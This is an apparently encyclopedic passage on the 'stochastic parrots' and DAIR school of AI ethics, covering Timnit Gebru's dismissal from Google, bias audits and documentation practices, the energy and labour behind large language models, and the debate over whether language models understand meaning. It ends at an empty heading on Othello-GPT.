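# The Stochastic Parrots and DAIR school of AI ethics

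## How the dismissals at Google led to the DAIR Institute

The stochastic parrots school is a loose group of researchers and critics of artificial intelligence (AI). It takes its name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Bender was a linguist and McMillan-Major a graduate student at the University of Washington, while Gebru and Mitchell, both computer scientists, had co-led an AI ethics team at Google. A stochastic parrot, in Bender's metaphor, is a program that recombines word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which gave the school an institutional home.

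The school makes three claims. First, large language models use a great deal of energy, undocumented data and human labour, and the people who bear these burdens are seldom the people who benefit. Second, the models do not understand the language they produce, however fluent it is. Third, attention should go to the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, while talk of human-level machines and human extinction serves the companies that build the systems. Among the school's members, Bender has done the most to argue the second claim and Gebru the third.

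A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Given a text, it returns a continuation or a score for how likely the text is. Bender and colleagues also use the term for programs that predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it. They trace the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949, and by the 1980s engineers were using such models in speech recognition and translation systems.

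By 2021, language models had grown much larger. Researchers measure their size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. BERT, which Google put into its search engine in 2019, had 340 million. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion in early 2021, more than 4,600 times as many as BERT. The training text grew more slowly, from 16 gigabytes for BERT to 745 for Switch-C, but even the web text used to train GPT-3 came to almost half a trillion words, far too many for anyone to read.

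### Gender Shades, Datasheets and Model Cards

Gebru built AI systems before she turned to the ethics of AI. Her doctorate at Stanford was in computer vision, which involves making software that interprets images. The journalist Tom Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that she and her collaborators identified 22 million cars in Google Street View photographs of 200 American cities. They showed that the makes and models on a street predicted who lived there and the local crime rate.

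In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program widely used in American courts wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. Gebru began to wonder whether the crime data in her own research reflected biased policing, and she wrote in the last chapter of her thesis that her work suffered from algorithmic bias too. Around the same time she counted six other Black people among the 8,500 attendees at the field's main conference. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote on Facebook afterwards. She was more worried about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers. This was an early version of the school's third claim, four years before the parrots paper.

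The first of the three works that set the school's method began with Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT who had noticed that face-detection software worked less well on Black people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. Existing test sets had too few dark faces to be much help. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of one set. They made up 79.6% of another, released by a US government agency, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of it.

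So the two researchers built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and the contrast in skin colour. A surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

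The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no program had an error rate above 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. Official portraits have steady light and faces turned to the camera, so awkward poses can hardly explain the gap, although Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings favour lighter skin. A single accuracy figure for all faces would have hidden most of the gap, as would separate figures for men and women or for dark and light skin, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. IBM and Microsoft, where Gebru worked at the time, both responded with contrite statements.

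Her main project at Microsoft was *Datasheets for Datasets*. As a young engineer at Apple, she had worked with the standard sheets that describe every electronic component, and she found nothing comparable for the data that went into AI systems. Programmers mostly used whatever data was easiest to get. A datasheet is a list of questions that the makers of a dataset answer in writing. They record why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, what is missing, how they collected it, and whether the people in it consented. They also record how they cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it is and isn't suited to, how they distribute it, and who will maintain it.

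Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators did the same for finished models in January 2019, under the name Model Cards. A model card records who built the model, its intended and excluded uses, the data used to train and test it, the performance measures used, and any ethical concerns and caveats. Its core is a set of test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, following the procedure used in Gender Shades. Google's cloud division adopted the cards and published one for its face-detection program.

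All three works treat an AI system as a product whose makers are responsible for its contents and failures. They also assume that the makers can find out what it contains. A person can read a datasheet for 1,270 portraits in an afternoon, but the makers of a dataset of half a trillion words from the web could not answer most of the questions on a datasheet. Language models, which Google was building, were therefore an obvious next target for Gebru and Mitchell.

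### The dispute over the paper

Mitchell had formed Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. The team had about a dozen members and mostly did research, but it sometimes got products changed. For instance, it noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, and a quiet talk with one of the product's engineers led to discussions that ended the practice. Both women also fought the company over its treatment of women and of Black employees. Gebru was blunter than Mitchell and admits that this made her enemies. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm".

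In September 2020 the two learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. The same month Gebru wrote to Bender to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and they agreed to write something together. Bender brought in McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from the team. Bender (2021) names the three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in slides for a talk on the paper. The paper gathered existing research on the energy that large models use, the web text they are trained on and the harm their output can do. It contained no new experiments, and Mitchell thought it would come across as boring.

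Gebru and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave different accounts of the internal review, she in an email to colleagues and he in one to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes both emails. Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy departments about it before she started writing. Dean wrote that the authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that someone had approved it without waiting for the reviewers. Both agree that the authors had internal approval when they submitted. Dean had also known of the project since at least October, when he told Gebru that he would "definitely learn from reading it".

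In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive above Gebru's manager, called her to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google authors by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, could read her the objections from a confidential document but not give her a copy. According to her notes, the document's unnamed writers complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and asserted that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems it described. They proposed no specific edits. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply in which she asked how she might revise the paper.

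Kacholia wrote back on Monday to ask for confirmation that the paper would be withdrawn or the names removed. On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the other to an internal list called Google Brain Women and Allies, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and advising colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was held accountable for the results.

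Kacholia replied the next night, "We cannot agree as you are requesting." She said Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

### A resignation or a firing

Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Dean told staff that she had set conditions for staying, including that Google identify everyone consulted in the review, and that the company had accepted "her decision to resign", an account Google has maintained since.

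Both sides agree on most of the facts, which fit Gebru's description better than Google's. She had offered to leave, on a later date to be arranged with the company, if Google did not meet her conditions. Google refused both the conditions and the later date, and cited her conduct as the reason for ending her employment sooner. An employer merely accepting a resignation would not need such a reason. Still, Gebru did give Google an ultimatum, and she put her offer to leave in writing.

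Dean wrote that the paper fell below Google's standard for publication because it ignored too much relevant work. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models without the later research on efficiency, and bias without the recent research on reducing it. The published version does describe techniques for shrinking models and tools that help researchers measure their energy use, though the draft that Google's reviewers saw may have had less of this. Even on Dean's account, the fault was missing citations, which authors normally fix by adding them. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, though one outside academic who saw it after submission called it "middle of the road".

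It is still unclear why Google reacted as it did. Simonite could not establish who had decided against the paper. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Google said that managers had kept their feedback vague for fear she would spread it around the company, and some observers suspected a turf war with other ethics teams that were closer to the product side. One employee who knew the review process said that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. The best evidence for this commercial explanation concerns a different paper on language models. After Gebru's exit, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had altered that paper, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. Gebru's history with management may explain why she was removed so quickly, but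 it cannot explain the lawyers' changes to the other paper.

Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to look into the matter and wrote to staff that the company had to accept responsibility for a prominent Black, female leader leaving unhappily. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru replied that he had apologised for the effect on the company, not for what had happened to her.

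Google suspended Mitchell on 20 January 2021, within weeks of Gebru's dismissal, saying that she had triggered a security system. She had written a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory, because she thought the same attitudes had led to Gebru's dismissal. Google fired her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents. Her lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true. Later that year she joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets.

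"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 with four listed authors. Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson were no longer listed, and Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". No author gave Google as an affiliation. This was one of the two outcomes Kacholia had asked for, though Google is unlikely to have intended the consequences.

Google folded the rest of the team into a larger group under Marian Croak, an executive who had earlier shown interest in the paper. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years at Google. Dean apologised for not handling the case with more sensitivity and promised researchers firmer guidance. In practice, this meant that lawyers and product teams became more involved in papers on sensitive or commercial topics. Google said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI. The organisers of the conference that published the paper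 dropped Google as a sponsor, and the Canadian academic Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had earlier brought into the field, concluded that real accountability "needs to come from the outside". Much of the school's later distrust of company research goes back to this episode, which supports a good part of it. Google's managers showed that they could stop a critical paper without naming its reviewers, but this backfired because the dispute made a survey article famous.

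### The institute

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after Kacholia's email. In its founding statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she set out the premise that the harms of AI are preventable and that the technology can serve people if the communities it affects help make it. This position is milder than the school's reputation suggests. The institute was to do AI research as well as criticise it.

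The institute is "distributed" in that researchers in different countries set their own agenda and study problems of the places they come from, instead of moving to a laboratory in California. Raesetje Sefala, one of the first fellows, used satellite images to trace racial segregation in South African neighbourhoods. Her analysis suggested, according to Tech Brew (2021), that most of the vacant land in one densely populated poor region had turned into wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017. Gebru's thesis used a similar technique to infer social facts from pictures of streets. Two former members of the Ethical AI team, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, later left Google to join Gebru at the institute, which has since become known for research on the workers who label and filter data for AI companies.

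DAIR began as a project of Code for Science and Society, an American nonprofit that hosts such ventures, and planned to incorporate separately later. It started with $3.7 million. The founding statement lists the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as funders. SiliconANGLE (2021) also included the Rockefeller Foundation among the donors of the initial sum, and Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) records a later grant of nearly $200,000.

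Foundation money made DAIR dependent on donors. Gebru wrote in The Guardian that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that antagonising a funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. At the launch, she planned for DAIR to earn a growing share of its income from consulting on AI ethics. That would reduce its reliance on donors, though it could also lose income by offending clients.

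On 30 September 2026, the Swedish foundation Right Livelihood gave Gebru one of its four awards for the year. The citation in its *2026 Announcement* (2026) begins "For challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence".

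## The energy, data and labour that large models consume

Bender and colleagues answered yes to the question in the parrots paper's subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" They concluded that developers should weigh the environmental and financial costs first, and gather no more text than they can document.

### Where the 284 tonnes came from

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* cites an estimate that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The estimate comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) and covers a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of designs for a model and keeps the best. Google researchers had run the search to improve a translation model called the Transformer. Strubell's team used details that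 Google published to estimate the emissions, but Bender and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the team had trained the model.

Google had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. A full-size Transformer needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight graphics chips, so Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours on the same hardware. They estimated the power draw at about 1.5 kilowatts, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the resulting 656,000 kilowatt-hours into emissions at the average rate for American electricity. The same method gave emissions of only 87 kilograms for training the full-size Transformer once. Bender and colleagues left that figure out but mentioned that training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across America.

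A month after the parrots paper appeared, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google and Berkeley recalculated the search's emissions in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). They found that Strubell's team had misread how the search worked. To save time and money, Google had tested its designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones.

| | Strubell and colleagues' assumption | Google's actual search | Overestimate |
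|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Full-size Transformer | Smaller Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Batch size (text processed per step) | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times |
| Chips | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 | 3.3 times |
| Data-centre overhead | 58% | 10% | 1.4 times |
| Carbon per kilowatt-hour | 0.423 kg | 0.431 kg | Almost none |

The first two errors together inflated the estimate about 18.7 times, and correcting them brings it down to 15.2 tonnes. Accounting for the better chips and the more efficient data centre brings it down to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original figure. This is less than an average person emits in a year, and about as much as three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back. Google used the winning design to train a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this reuse saved 48.5 tonnes, more than the search had emitted.

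Patterson's team had an interest in the result, since it included everyone who had run the search and Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's handling of the parrots paper. Outsiders cannot check the team's power measurements, but they can check the factor of 18.7 against the published description of the search, and Strubell gave the team suggestions on its paper. Patterson and colleagues admitted that Google had scattered the necessary details over several parts of the search's description. Like Strubell's team, they wanted researchers to publish energy use so that nobody would have to guess it afterwards.

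The number was badly wrong, but training a large model can still take a lot of energy. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly twice the mistaken figure and about as much as 110 average people emit in a year. Bender and colleagues would have had a stronger example if OpenAI had published GPT-3's emissions in 2020.

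But the same calculations show that a larger model does not always take more energy to train. Google's Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a seventh of the energy in training. It used only 0.1% of its parameters on each piece of text, while GPT-3 used all of them. Bender and colleagues listed parameter counts to show how fast models were growing, but those counts are a poor guide to the models' effect on the climate.

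### Cheap queries and rising demand

Large models use energy after training as well as during it, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" notes that running a model might use more than training it in the long run. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80% to 90% of machine-learning computation goes into running trained models. For years outsiders could only guess how much energy this took. One widely used estimate from 2023 put a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours.

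Google published its own measurement in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes the electricity used by the machines that run the Gemini chatbot, including idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead, and divides it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. A year earlier it had used 33 times as much, and most of the improvement came from changes to the models. The research group Epoch AI independently estimated a similar 0.3 watt-hours for ChatGPT, so there is little reason to think Google's figure is far off for simple queries.

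Google's figure for the energy used per prompt leaves out training, images and video. It is also a median, which Google chose because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give Google's total. The carbon figure is even more flattering because it gives Google credit for the clean electricity it buys. Based on the grids that supply the data centres, emissions per kilowatt-hour are more than three and a half times as high.

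Data centres' total demand for electricity is growing fast. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In November the agency projected roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). These totals include computing unrelated to AI, but consumption by data centres focused on AI rose by 50% in 2025.

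Simple queries explain very little of this. The IEA calculates that using AI to answer every conventional web search in the world would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video, reasoning at length or working through a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. If 99 tasks out of 100 are text prompts that use 0.24 watt-hours each, and the other task uses a thousand times as much, the median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the one heavy task uses about ten times as much energy as the other 99 combined. Training and a growing number of users add to the total, so it can rise even while the energy per task falls at least tenfold a year, as the IEA says it has.

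Efficiency gains have not settled the argument about energy. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) makes the prediction in its title on the condition that the whole field adopts the best practices it describes. The IEA's totals do not separate training from use, so they cannot show whether the prediction has come true, but the industry's total electricity use has not levelled off.

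Bender and colleagues cared as much about who bears the environmental harm from large models as about how great it is. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The corrected figures don't refute this argument, since even a small harm can fall on the wrong people, but they do limit its force. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, so nearly all of the danger to the Maldives comes from other sources.

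The claim about who benefits also looks weaker now. Patterson and colleagues pointed to a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters that emitted 4.3 tonnes in training and translated 100 languages into English. Quality improved most for languages with little training text. It improved more for Yoruba than for Spanish, for example. Google chose a favourable example, but it shows that scale can help speakers of smaller languages.

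The clearest unfairness today may be to people who live near data centres. The IEA reports that communities are opposing new projects, that data centres could raise electricity prices in some places, and that developers, mostly in the United States, are planning on-site gas-fired generators because grid connections take too long. Gebru still makes the environmental argument. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) introduces her as exposing the "devastating environmental toll" of data centres that she thinks aren't really necessary. Whether they are necessary depends on what the models are worth, which can't be determined from energy statistics.

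### Who gets into the training data

Bender and colleagues argued that a dataset drawn from the whole web may not represent everyone, because each step from the text's writers to the finished dataset favours the same people.

Internet access is more common among the young and in rich countries, and only some of the people who have it contribute to the sites that developers rely on for training data. In 2016, 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, while surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people away, and one study documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them.

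Next, developers decide which pages to collect. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links that people had posted on Reddit. For GPT-3 it started from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and trained a program to pick out the pages most similar to GPT-2's data, so Reddit users' choices shaped the larger dataset too. Pages that few others link to are easy to miss. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination.

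Finally, developers clean the data they have collected. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google used for Switch-C, leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words concern sex, and a few are racial slurs or terms such as "swastika". This filter removes pornography and some hate speech, but because the list includes words like "twink" that gay people use about themselves, it also removes pages that LGBTQ people wrote for each other.

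The last step has the best evidence. Bender and colleagues inferred the effect from the list without measuring it. Later in 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues, including Mitchell, measured it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. It removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in the English the researchers associated with white Americans.

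The Reddit figures are weaker evidence, because Reddit's users chose the links but mostly did not write the pages behind them. Bender and colleagues also went beyond their evidence when they wrote that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. They had statistics on who takes part online but no comparable measure of opinions. An earlier study had, however, found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's data, and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

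A dataset also stops at a date, while attitudes keep changing. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that a model keeps reproducing the views of the period its text came from. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and returned to articles about earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned from the older, less complete coverage. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That prediction now looks wrong, as the leading companies release new models several times a year. But the new models still learn from a lot of old text, and a movement that the media ignore may leave little new text to learn from.

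### Documentation debt and Goldberg's objections

Bender and colleagues argue against building a model first and testing it for bias afterwards, because testers find only the biases they look for. They have to know in advance which groups to check, and most start from the categories in American law, which may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. The automatic tools they use are also biased. One popular program for detecting abusive language rated sentences as more abusive when they merely mentioned marginalised groups.

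"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation where a developer's dataset is undocumented and already too large to document. Extending the idea behind "Datasheets for Datasets", it recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover, so that they know what the data contains. Developers would also choose what to include, instead of taking everything and trying to remove the worst of it.

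Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, read an early draft of *Stochastic Parrots* and thought the final version was much better. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, written in January 2021, he endorsed most of the paper and urged people to read it, but objected that model size was the wrong target and that the paper argued only one side (Goldberg, 2021).

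He was largely right that bias does not depend on size. BERT learned from far less text than its successors but still associated mentions of disabled people with more negative words. The face datasets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were tiny by comparison and badly skewed. Shrinking a web dataset at random would keep all its biases. Energy use also depends heavily on a model's design, as the Switch Transformer showed. But his objection fails for documentation, because the difficulty there comes from size. A small team can read a sample of a huge dataset and count the websites it came from, but cannot ask every writer whether they consented.

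His other objection is harder to assess, because Bender and colleagues described their paper as a critical overview of risks and acknowledged that any definition of acceptable language is political. Still, they wrote little about the benefits of large models or the case for a model that reflects how people actually write. Someone who wants to study prejudice, or to build a filter that recognises it, needs prejudiced text. Their preference for including underrepresented communities is reasonable, but they gave few arguments for it to readers who don't already share it.

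The largest developers did not adopt the remedy. Models kept growing, as Bender and colleagues had expected they would for as long as growth improved performance. Disclosure got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not disclose how the company had built its training dataset, citing competition and safety. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is far less detailed than a datasheet.

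The idea did better among researchers who share their models openly. BigScience, a collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated, assembled and documented 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages for its model BLOOM, and volunteers chose many of the sources. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released Dolma, a dataset of three trillion words and word fragments, with a datasheet in August 2023. Both projects adopted the documentation but not the limit on size. Their datasets were too large for people to read, so they relied on software and samples to describe them.

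### The people who do the data work

Companies use software to clean the data, but they also pay people, often through contractors in poorer countries, to label images, remove violent posts and rate a chatbot's answers. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which needed the labels to train a filter.

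The parrots paper has sections on energy and data but none on labour. Bender has since taken up the subject. In July 2025 she and Alex Hanna published *The hidden labor that makes AI work*, an excerpt from their book *The AI Con*. Her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) lists "ghost work", labour that companies keep out of sight, among the ways the industry dehumanises people.

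The Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in July 2024, is a project of DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli. It is modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. The project began with fifteen data workers, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, who investigated their own workplaces. They chose their own questions and the form of their work, such as an essay, podcast or film, with support from trained researchers. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former content moderator in Nairobi, described mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators there.

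Workers may tell a former colleague things they would not tell a visiting academic, particularly if they have signed confidentiality agreements. The method is useful for learning what the work is like and what can go wrong, but not for estimating how common these injuries are, because the participants were not a random sample and had their own reasons for taking part.

An earlier and broader study by Miceli and Julian Posada, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), examined three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents for data workers, interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, and observed the work. The instructions led workers to label data according to the clients' view of the world. Workers who disagreed had little opportunity to say so, because they depended on the income and the software measured how well they complied.

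This adds a step to the chain that Bender and colleagues traced. Even when data labellers live in Caracas or Buenos Aires, their labels mostly record what a client elsewhere wanted to see. A datasheet would therefore have to include the labellers' instructions and terms of employment, as well as the text.

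## Whether language models understand what they write

Besides objecting to what large models cost, Bender argues that a language model understands none of the text it produces. She took this position before the parrots paper, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper written with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. *Climbing towards NLU* argues that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

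### The octopus and the bear

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is written M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke, such as informing, requesting or socializing. To understand an expression is to retrieve i given e. A listener starts from the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same from one use to the next, and then guesses the intent from what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the conventional meaning gives little help, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

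The octopus thought experiment is meant to show what a learner without this relation would be missing. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and very good at statistics, but he knows no English and cannot see the islands. Eventually he can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself.

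O manages small talk, because his replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he sends something B often typed after similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept it. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so his reply would expose him if the bear didn't kill A first.

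The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. A learner cannot work out a relation from examples of only one side of it.
3. A language model's training data contain expressions and nothing else.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

The premise about training data is true by definition, because Bender and Koller reserve the term "language model" for systems trained only to predict strings. Critics dispute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning and their claim that text holds too little evidence about the world it describes.

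Bender and Koller use two deliberately unfair tests to defend the idea that form alone isn't enough to learn meaning. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) replaces the octopus with a person who sits in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food but no company. Every book with pictures or non-Thai text has been removed. Bender argues that the person could learn Thai only by bringing in outside information, for instance by recognizing the translation of a book they already know.

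They also cite studies in which Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German, and babies picked up Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from broadcasts. This is good evidence about children, but a program that processes half a trillion words need not learn the same way.

Bender and Koller conceded more than their critics usually mention. They accepted that a learner equipped to recognise unit tests in GitHub's code could pick up some of Java's meaning, because the tests state the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They exempted models trained on labelled examples, and agreed that pictures paired with text could teach some meaning. They also acknowledged that programs had learned to translate from separate, unmatched texts in two languages, and wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation software, it would seem to contradict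 their conclusion. They avoided the contradiction by suggesting that accurate translation might not require understanding, but this removed one of the few tests that could show their theory to be wrong.

Bender and Koller made one prediction that was easy to check. When they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", four of its continuations answered seven, six, ten and five, and another gave no answer. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had published GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers after a few examples in its prompt.

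### Readers who supply the sense

Bender and colleagues built the parrot metaphor on this argument in 2021. They wrote that a language model's data are only form, so it is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability. It seems to do more, they added, because people make sense of a text by imagining what its writer knows, believes and wants, and they can't easily stop when there is no writer. In the octopus story, A supplied all the meaning of "Cool idea, great job!"

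*Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by Bender (2026), gives the classic case of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. Misplaced trust in fluent text can cause harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

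This part of the theory has held up well, but it doesn't show that language models lack understanding, because people would see understanding in the text just as readily if it were there. Bender and colleagues based their case that it was absent on the octopus thought experiment and on experiments with BERT, whose score on one test of argument comprehension fell to chance once researchers neutralised the verbal cues that gave the answers away. They also claimed, more boldly, that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world", and can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That claim is about the inside of a program, which researchers can examine.

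### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition of meaning that the octopus thought experiment depends on. They hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Nobody learns "justice", "prime number" or "quark" by having someone point to an example, and text is full of evidence about how such words relate. If they are right, nobody can tell from a model's training data or objective whether it has meanings. One has to look at how its internal states relate to each other, which Bender and Koller, arguing from principle, do not do.

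A second reply accepts that reference matters but denies that each speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. People can talk about the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community that has used those names before them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to things in much the same way.

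Both replies work better for "quark" than for "rope". Someone who knew every sentence about rope but had never seen or touched anything still couldn't pick out a rope, and neither could the octopus. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, used Helen Keller's writings to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. In a lecture in February 2026 Bender objected that he had not shown that models are like people, and that the comparison dehumanises deafblind people. Keller also had touch and a teacher, which text-only models lack. But if concepts can form without some of the usual senses, grounding comes in degrees, and a sharp line between form and meaning is harder to defend.

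Researchers had not settled the question before ChatGPT came out. In a 2022 survey, about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Othello-GPT

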